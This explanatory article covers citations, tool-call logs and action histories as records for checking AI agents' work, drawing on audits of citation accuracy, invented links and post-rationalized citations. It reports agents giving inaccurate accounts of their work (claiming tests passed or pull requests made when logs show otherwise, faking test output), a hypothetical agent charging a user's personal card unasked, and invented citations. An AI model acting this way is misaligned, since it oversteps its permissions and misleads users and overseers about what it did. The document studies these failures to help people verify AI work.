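# Citations, tool-call logs and action histories as checkable records of AI work

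## What records an AI system can leave of its work

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, started out answering in text. Many now work as agents, which carry out tasks in steps and use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent may open dozens of pages, edit files or fill in an order form before it finishes. The person who set the task usually sees little of this. They get an output, such as a research report, a repaired program or a plane ticket, and often a few sentences from the model describing how it did the work.

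An AI agent's research report has links to its sources, and the software that carried out the agent's searches can keep a list of those searches. A record is anything kept of what an AI system did that a person can compare with the world. Records matter most when the user cannot judge the output by looking at it, as is usual with a forty-page report or a thousand lines of code.

### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

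*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) starts from a change in how people instruct software. With older software, users specified each operation, such as deleting a word or opening an address. They can now describe the outcome they want to an AI system, such as "Write a TODO app", and the system works out the operations itself. The user and the system then have three things to agree on.

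Specification alignment is agreement between the user and the AI on what the AI should do. For example, a coding assistant might restate the request as an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user can correct that description before going further. Process alignment is agreement on how the AI should do it, such as which libraries and coding style to use. Evaluation alignment concerns the final check, when the user finds out whether the app works, perhaps by running it in an isolated environment, and ideally comes to understand the code too. "Alignment" here concerns one person and one task, a much narrower matter than whether an AI system's goals are safe.

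Records help users control how an AI system works and check what it produces. Terry and colleagues point out that a user who wants control over a process needs to be able to observe it. Reviewing the process also helps the user judge the result. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, extend the scheme to agents with a hypothetical case. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports: "Your flight is booked. All set." The flight is suitable, but the fault lies in how the agent paid for it, and nobody could tell that from the message. A list of the agent's actions would include the change of card.

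Much of what happens in a model can't be recorded in any such list. A language model turns words into long strings of numbers and does arithmetic on them, and even specialists can follow only fragments of this arithmetic. Terry and colleagues therefore see a use for a surrogate process, a simplified account of how the AI produced its output that the user can understand and steer. They adapt the term from "surrogate model", a simplified version of a complex model.

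Terry and colleagues give the example of an Excel add-in that Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built for *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). The user types a request, and a code-writing model turns it into Python, which runs without the user seeing it. An ordinary program then translates the Python into numbered steps in plain English, which Terry and colleagues call pseudocode. The user can edit these steps and submit them as a new request.

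Liu and colleagues describe a journalist who has a table of astronauts and asks a tool for each one's average mission length. Some cells come back empty. Reading the tool's second step, she finds that it divided hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS is the prefix for space shuttle flights, so anyone who flew only on other craft has a count of zero and an empty cell. The step also reveals an error that left no empty cell. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over one shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight, so his average is 1,653.5 hours, but the tool counted only the shuttle flight and gave 3,307. She rewrites the step to count the commas in the list and add one, then runs it again.

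The steps represent the code well, though not perfectly. When Liu and colleagues used the steps to generate new code, its output matched the original's about 85% of the time, both on 126 test requests and on 191 requests from participants in their study. The steps represent only the code and don't explain why the model produced a rule about "STS", a kind of question that Liu and colleagues set aside.

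### Descriptions and records

A surrogate process is a description, and so is a narrated account, which is the system's own explanation of what it did or how it reasoned. The spreadsheet steps are reliable for a description because a fixed procedure derives them from code that actually ran. Terry and colleagues also allow for a looser kind of surrogate process, in which an AI produces a result and then works out a more controllable way to reach something similar. A user would be wrong to treat that as a history of the work. A narrated account is even less constrained because the model that did the work also writes the account, and experiments have found that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer.

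In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of what the agents had executed, across 5,115 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. Much of the gap comes from the measure, which matches each claim to at most one action. A typical message made four claims and a typical session had 59 actions, so even if each claim matched a different action, the message would have scored about 7%.

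An agent's report can seem plausible on its own but not match what the agent did. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through test files but never run a test. Another reported creating a pull request (a formal proposal to merge changes into a project), but its log contained only file reads and eleven commands for inspecting an automated build.

### One tool call, step by step

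The log is useful for such comparisons because the model does not write it. Following a single tool call makes clear who does.

A model by itself can only produce output for other software to act on. Engineers call the ordinary software around it the scaffold or, increasingly, the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi prefer "harness" in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). At the start, the scaffold gives the model a description of the available tools and the input each one takes.

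A tool call begins when the model writes a structured request containing the name of a tool and its inputs. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the tool is a weather service and the inputs are San Francisco and Celsius. The model also writes a sentence saying that it will check the weather. Software acts only on the request. The sentence is narration, and a model could write it without making a request.

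Next the scaffold runs the request, since the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The weather service returns "15 degrees", and the scaffold adds this result to the conversation, labeled with the identifier of the request it answers. If the service is down, the scaffold can add the error message instead and flag it as an error. The model then writes either another request or its answer to the user.

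The scaffold also copies the model's request and the tool's result into a file, the tool-call log. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop of request, execution and returned result, including the matching identifiers, so more than one company uses this design.

A model can influence the results that a log records. For example, it can request a command that only prints "all tests passed", and the log will then contain those words as a genuine result. A careful reader therefore checks the command as well as its output. Logs can also have gaps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a recorder built for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with triggers that make an entry before and after each tool use. Some tool use can bypass these triggers, so the recorder also keeps an unchanged copy of the session transcript and marks any line it cannot interpret.

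The developer's software doesn't run every tool call. For example, Anthropic's servers carry out web searches for Claude and send the application a report of the search and its results, so the application's log of the search is a copy of Anthropic's report. Another concern is that whoever keeps a log may be able to alter it later.

An action history is broader than a tool-call log. It lists the steps of one agent run in order, often with screenshots and the agent's comments, and papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. The comments make it part record and part narration. Software that tidies a history for human readers can add further interpretation. In Kim and colleagues' system, a fixed procedure extracts the events, then a model groups them into phases and links claims to evidence. They warn that the grouping, unlike the events, is an interpretation.

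Many users never see a full history of an agent's actions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents, with a cutoff at the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed action traces along with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace of the tool calls, so their users can't see most of the record.

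A model writes a citation as it writes the rest of an answer, but the citation points to something outside the model that a reader can open. How much the surrounding software contributes varies widely. A chatbot that produces a title and a link from memory may cite a page that does not exist. The feature described in Anthropic's *Citations* reduces this risk. Software splits the user's documents into sentences, the model marks in a standard format which passage goes with which claim, and software converts the mark into the quoted text and its position in the document. The quoted words therefore come from the source, but the model still chooses the passage for each citation and may leave a claim uncited. Anthropic advises developers who extract data this way to check that each value has a citation.

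### An invented example

Suppose someone asks an agent how much ridership on the Port Ellery ferry grew in 2024. The ferry, its figures and everything below are invented. The scaffold keeps this log:

```
1  search   "Port Ellery ferry passengers 2023 2024"   -> 8 results
2  open     result 3, "Ferry Annual Report 2024"       -> page text, 2,310 words
3  python   (463500 - 412000) / 412000                 -> 0.125
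4  finish   answer sent to user
```

The cited answer is "Ridership grew by 12.5% in 2024, from 412,000 passengers to 463,500. Source: Ferry Annual Report 2024." Below it, the model adds a narrated account: "I compared several sources, settled on the operator's annual report as the most reliable, and calculated the increase."

The user can tell from the log that the agent opened one page and ran the calculation, and can quickly redo the sum. The log also casts doubt on whether the agent compared several sources, because it had at most the short extracts that a search engine returns with each result for the others. Line 2 records only the length of the page, so the user has to follow the citation to check whether the two passenger figures are in the report.

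Suppose the cited page gives the ferry's passenger totals for 2023 and 2024, along with a note that the ferry was out of service for six weeks in 2023. Every line of the log is then true, the citation leads to the right page and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer still misleads because the growth came entirely from the extra weeks of service. The ferry carried about 8,960 passengers per week of service in 2023 and about 8,910 in 2024.

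Unlike the log and the citation, the narrated account includes a reason for choosing the annual report: it was the most reliable source. The user can't check this reason, since line 2 would look the same if the model had picked the third result because its title resembled the search terms.

### Three questions to put to a record

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on agent traces, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Two runs can also end with the same claims resting on the same evidence after quite different sequences of steps, so no one can reconstruct a run from the evidence alone.

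A reader can ask three questions about a citation, tool-call log or action history. Is it true and complete, meaning that the steps in it took place and no important step is missing? If every line of it is true, does it give good grounds to accept the output? Does it show why the system acted as it did?

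## Citations in AI search answers and research reports

Users who never see a tool-call log still see citations. Chatbots that search the web put links in their answers. Research agents, which companies sell as "deep research", search many sources and write long reports that can have more than a hundred links. A reader can follow a link to check whether the page exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers have done this for many thousands of citations, mostly with software. They usually find that the page is real and on the right subject, but it supports the claim much less often.

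### How a citation gets into an answer

A model can write a citation from memory, but the cited page may not exist. With a search tool, it can link its sentences to the search results as it writes. Alternatively, the model can write its text first, and a later step looks for sources that fit. A source found this way may support a sentence, but the model didn't use it to write that sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two methods and points to earlier work that found a trade-off between citing more of the claims and citing them correctly.

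Commercial products can cite links from memory as well as from search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the searches behind the answers. About 5% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited did not appear among their search results, compared with under 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues attribute the extra links to the models' memory, though this is an inference.

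Even when a link comes from a search, the model may have retrieved very little of the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines the logs of 65 reports by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Luna cited 496 documents and opened 95 of them. For most of the others, it had only the extract returned by the search tool, typically 585 characters, or about a hundred words. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited. The log shows which documents a model opened, but a reader can't tell from the citations, which look the same either way.

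Many research agents add further stages because they consist of several models working in sequence. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. A "searcher" condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a "researcher" turns the extracts into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The paper compares this to the game of telephone, since any model can lose a citation or garble the claim attached to it.

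### Links to pages that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses exist. They requested the addresses cited by ten models and research agents in answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed and had since gone dead. If the archive had no copy from any date, they counted the address as invented.

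By this test, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links, and between 5% and 18% of links failed for either reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates of both and cited the most links, 113 per question. OpenAI's research agent cited 41 per question, and 10.1% of them failed. About two-thirds of those failed links had archived copies, which is consistent with a system that finds its links through a slightly outdated search index. For four other OpenAI models, none of the failed links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were not taking their links from search results, but each model had only 18 to 35 failures.

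The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses where a website had refused their automated request. But gaps in the archive raise the measured rates, so the true rates could be lower. More recently, Amani and colleagues sorted links into similar categories and estimated that 1–2% were invented, both in the donated chats and in tests of newer models.

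Software can catch most dead and invented links before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a small tool that runs the same two checks and had three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of addresses remained unclassified, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The results also depend on how well the model uses the tool. In an early trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check and then kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

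### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation correctness means that the cited page supports the sentence, which a reader can check by opening the page. It is separate from whether the model used the page when writing the sentence. The standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023).

Citation recall is the share of sentences making claims about the world that are fully supported by their citations. Liu and colleagues would require a source even for an obvious claim such as "The Pope is Catholic", but not for "Would you like to learn more?", which makes no claim.

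Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A citation counts if its page supports the whole sentence. If no single cited page does that but the cited pages together do, each citation whose page supports part of the sentence also counts. If an answer has N citations, of which F count for full support and P count for partial support, precision is (F + P) / N.

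Suppose a search tool writes a five-sentence paragraph about the fictional Port Ellery ferry and cites five pages, A to E.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ferry carried 463,500 passengers in 2024. | A | A, the annual report, gives this figure | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. It makes 22 crossings a day in summer and 14 in winter. | B, C | B has only the summer timetable, C only the winter one | Yes | 2 of 2 |
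| 3. The newest boat entered service in 2019 and runs on batteries. | D | D gives the year but describes a diesel engine | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. Most passengers are commuters. | None | | No | |
| 5. Adult fares rose in March 2024. | A, E | E, a news story, reports the rise; A does not mention fares | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. Both timetables count because neither alone supports all of sentence 2. Page D supports half of sentence 3 but doesn't count, because the other half has no support.

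A tool can do well on either measure at the expense of the other. If it cited the entire web after every sentence, it would have high recall but low precision. If it cited a source only for its safest sentence, it would have perfect precision but low recall. Neither measure establishes whether a sentence is true. Most of the ferry's passengers may well be commuters even if the cited source doesn't say so, and the annual report may have the total wrong even if the sentence matches it.

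Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge the answers of four search tools (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) to a pool of 1,450 queries. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. These figures describe products from early 2023 and are now outdated, but researchers still use the measures.

### Audits of research agents

Research agents came later and do far more searching before they write. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine public search tools and research agents on 303 questions. Just over half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Software split each answer into statements, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) compared the statements with the sources the answer listed.

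This design distinguishes citations that don't support their statements from statements that no listed source supports, whether cited or not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy, which they define as the share of citations that support their statements, of 40% to 80%, though GPT-5 with ordinary web search fell below that range, at 31.4%. GPT-5 as a research agent had the highest accuracy, at 79.1%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. For four of the other research agents, the unsupported share was between 54% and 98%.

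Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations per report were accurate. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, a typical report had no supported relevant statements. Most of the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge had marked irrelevant. The audit is good evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but weaker evidence of how common they were in any one product.

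Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers published a larger comparison of models in May 2026. They had 14 models write cited reports on research questions from two public collections. A program picked out each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers checked whether each link worked, then had an LLM judge decide whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates.

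For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. How often the pages supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open-source models often failed to produce a cited report.

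Onweller and colleagues also varied how much an agent could search by capping its tool calls at seven levels. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

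The shares of working links and on-topic pages both stayed above 92% at every level. Onweller and colleagues explain the decline as information overload. They argue that a model given more passages more easily attaches a fact to the wrong source. That is plausible, but an agent capped at two tool calls also probably writes a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. A cleaner test would hold the claims fixed and vary only the number of sources.

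Hirsch and colleagues used logs to find where errors begin. They ran three open-source research agents on 20 questions and traced each sentence in the final reports that its citations failed to support. They first checked the sentence against the inputs of the model that wrote the report. If those inputs supported it and the citations had come through intact, they moved back to the model that had supplied the material, and so on until they reached the error or an original web page. They compared the claims with the page text saved in the log, so it didn't matter if a page had since changed or gone behind a paywall.

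Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. In about 70% of the orchestrator's errors, its material supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which is no use to a reader. More seriously, about 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, were inventions, often a precise statistic with a link to a page that did not contain it.

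A low recall score can therefore mean that a report is badly referenced or that much of it is made up. Bad referencing can be at least partly fixed. Hirsch and colleagues added one instruction to AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, and recall on a larger set of questions rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The gain is only slightly larger than the margin of error on each figure.

Missing citations are common in ordinary chatbots too. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and looked for support, first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results that the answer did not cite. The nearest citation supported 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited search results, which a reader would need the search log to find. At least 15–20% of claims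 had no support in any of these places, and these were also the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

When a report draws on many sources, each source may support part of a conclusion that the sources together don't justify. Checking sentences one at a time misses this problem, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing. Their October 2026 study includes several models released since the earlier audits.

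In one example, an agent compared two ways of building AI systems that handle both text and images. It concluded that representing images as tokens, the units in which language models process text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one paper it cited, people preferred pictures from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on an automatic test, and the agent's conclusion left that out.

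To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extract a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, a "support" agent collects passages from the cited documents that back it, and a "skeptic" agent collects passages that limit or contradict it. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). A score of 3 or more means the reader would get a materially wrong impression of the evidence.

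On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini's research agent. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions to check the judge, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that rate held for Opus 5.5, its share would fall from 52% to about 32%, before adding any conclusions that the judge missed. The differences between systems are large enough that the broad ranking probably still holds.

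When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited and had them write their reports again, the share of smoothed conclusions fell only modestly, from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Adding instructions to match the strength of claims to the evidence brought the shares down to 12% and 25%. The instructions alone had a much smaller effect, presumably because a model can't report a limitation that it hasn't seen.

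*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model on personal hardware. When the model was given more of the text of its sources, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. This is consistent with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found with more searching, because an agent can collect many more sources while reading very little of each.

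### How far to trust the scores

The audits use different rules, and this alone can change a score substantially. Onweller and colleagues treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. They also check a sentence against each of its cited pages separately, and a page fails if it lacks any of the sentence's facts.

Under those rules, a strict judge would give the ferry paragraph 25%, compared with a precision of 67% by Liu and colleagues' definition. Sentence 4, about commuters, has no citation, so it is paired with the pages cited in sentence 5, A and E. That makes eight pairs to judge instead of six citations. Both new pairs fail because neither page mentions commuters. The strict judge would also fail both timetables, since each supports only half of sentence 2. The only pairs that pass are sentence 1 with page A and sentence 5 with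 page E.

The rule about preceding sentences has a reasonable purpose, because writers do put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. Liu and colleagues' method, which counts only citations inside the sentence, would treat the rest of the paragraph as unsupported. But Onweller and colleagues' rule penalizes a system for leaving general remarks uncited, as many careful human writers do. The rule may also explain some of the decline with more tool calls, if longer reports have longer stretches without citations.

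Page length is another possible source of error. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the topic check. They don't mention cutting pages for the factual check, but if they did, the judge would have failed any claim whose support came after the cut.

Each model's score in the main comparison probably rests on about 30 reports, although Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions. The rates at which models produced a valid report, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7%, all match whole numbers out of 30 and couldn't come from 130 questions. They also don't say how many citations are behind the results for different numbers of tool calls, and an agent limited to two calls can't have cited much.

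The LLM judges used to check citations do not always agree with people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared theirs with human raters on 100 decisions about factual support and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. They excluded the roughly 15% of pages in their audit that would not load. Hirsch and colleagues' method matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. Their task had six possible labels, and people also disagreed with each other on it. Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement on the simpler question of whether a page supports a claim.

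A citation fails when a judge, applying a particular rule, does not find the claim on the cited page, so none of these scores is a rate of false statements. Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable than the percentages themselves, and the most reliable finding is that cited pages are on topic more often than they contain the claim. This matters to readers because a quick glance at a cited page will confirm only its topic.

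### Whether readers check

Most people do not open the pages that AI search summaries cite. In 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries with links to sources above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 US adults who shared their browsing data from March 2025. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, these adults made 68,879 searches, 12,593 of which produced a summary. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

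Hardly anyone who saw a bad citation in a summary would have discovered the problem by clicking on it. However, many searches are too trivial to need checking, and some people will have checked in other ways.

Someone who commissions a long report has more reason to check its citations than someone reading a search answer, but also far more citations to check. In *DeepTRACE*, reports from GPT-5's research agent averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or nearly 200 citations per report. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than six hours. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the main burden is finding which passage supports which sentence and what the agent ignored. They want research agents to link each important claim to specific evidence, including evidence against it. Citations that quote the supporting passage, as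 Anthropic's feature does for user-supplied documents, would remove part of that work.

Citations also influence readers who never open them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed search models side by side and voted for the better one. They collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations, and the quality of those citations made little difference.

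Miroyan and colleagues had a language model sort the citations in about 800 conversations into those that supported their claim, those that were irrelevant to it and those that contradicted it. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which uses pairwise votes to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer is related to its chance of winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Raising *e* to these coefficients shows that a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. A unit here is a step on the paper's normalized scale, not a single citation. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, since an answer with many citations may also be better in ways that the model does not capture.

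An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decide which answers have citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This second result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to check. Some may have lost trust because of what they found, and others may have checked because they were already suspicious.

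In the 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues asked their judges how helpful and informative each answer seemed, and found that higher ratings went with lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96). They suspect this is because a tool that copies its sources nearly word for word will have accurate citations, but the copied sentences may not answer the question. A company that tuned its search tool only to please users could therefore end up with worse citations.

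Opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to look up the cases that a court filing cites. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions about filings with AI-invented material, usually fake citations. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had relied on precedents that ChatGPT made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The list includes only cases where a court noticed the problem, so it can't show what share of filings contain invented citations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)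 describes a ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that such filings waste the time and money of the court and the other side. Answers from specialized legal research tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI tools that retrieve real legal documents gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time.

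## Citations to sources the model did not use

Checking a citation usually means opening the page and looking for the claim. A citation can pass this check even if the model did not use the page, because the model can state a fact it learned in training and then cite a page that happens to agree.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question and the model writes its answer with those passages as input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a citation's correctness, which the audits of research reports measure, from its faithfulness, meaning that the model drew on the cited passage when it wrote the sentence. The table adapts the paper's example, in which a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany.

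| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the answer | The passage names Berlin as the capital, and the model took the answer from it. | The passage names Berlin as the capital, but the model answered from memory and cited the passage because it agreed. |
| The passage does not support the answer | The model drew on a passage that mentions only that Bonn is no longer the capital. | The model answered from memory and cited a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". |

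A reader can't tell the two correct citations apart, because both have the same answer, link and passage. Wallat and colleagues would not call the Bonn citation faithful, because their definition requires support as well as use. Keeping support and use separate makes it easier to see what each experiment measured.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for a model answering without regard to the source passages and then citing one that fits. Systems that add sources after finishing the text do this by design. The researchers wanted to know whether it also happens when a model has the passages from the start and writes the citations itself.

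### The planting experiment

A model's output doesn't reveal which passage it used, so researchers change the passages and check how the answer and citations respond. If they alter the relevant fact in a cited passage, the answer should change, or the model should rely on other evidence. If they add irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same. Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations remain unchanged in this second case.

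The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five short passages with each one. After the model answered with citations, the researchers took a short phrase that it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They then ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase. The added phrase is not evidence about penguins, so a model that cites passages for their evidence should ignore it.

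The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random. The rate was 55% for passages that the answer already cited for something else, and 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is the share of re-runs in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had baited. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower. The model repeated its old statement in only 63–70% of re-runs, and the 57% seems to leave out the rest. The researchers had prepared 1,344 cases, but the 12% is 116 out of 936. If they calculated the 57% in the same way, the bait worked in about 36–40% of all re-runs of that kind.

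### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one case, they asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there.

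A model might also have cited the altered passage without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control, in which nothing is planted:

Attributable rate = (rate of citing the passage with planting) − (rate of citing it without planting)

In their main test, they add words to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite for that sentence. Here the control rate is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chooses its most probable next word, it writes the original answer again, which did not cite the passage.

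This shortcut would not work for a system that chooses its words with some randomness. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a search agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer identical prompts again, and 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a given page changed. A planting experiment on a commercial product would have to measure its control.

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages from unrelated questions and in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The table gives the attributable rates, which count only citations for the sentence that the words came from. The first three question sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

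| Question set | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had deliberately picked such passages, so with nothing planted, the model cited them somewhere in the answer in 100% of cases. It cited the altered passages in 79–90% of cases, but that high rate came entirely from the choice of passages and isn't evidence of post-rationalization. The stricter count in the table still shows an effect, though only RAGTruth had enough questions of this kind for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues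 report for similar passages doesn't necessarily have this flaw, since they looked for citations of the planted phrase itself.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train many search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with a reference answer, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a match. This reward does not check whether the agent tracks where its answers come from, though the agent might learn to do so anyway.

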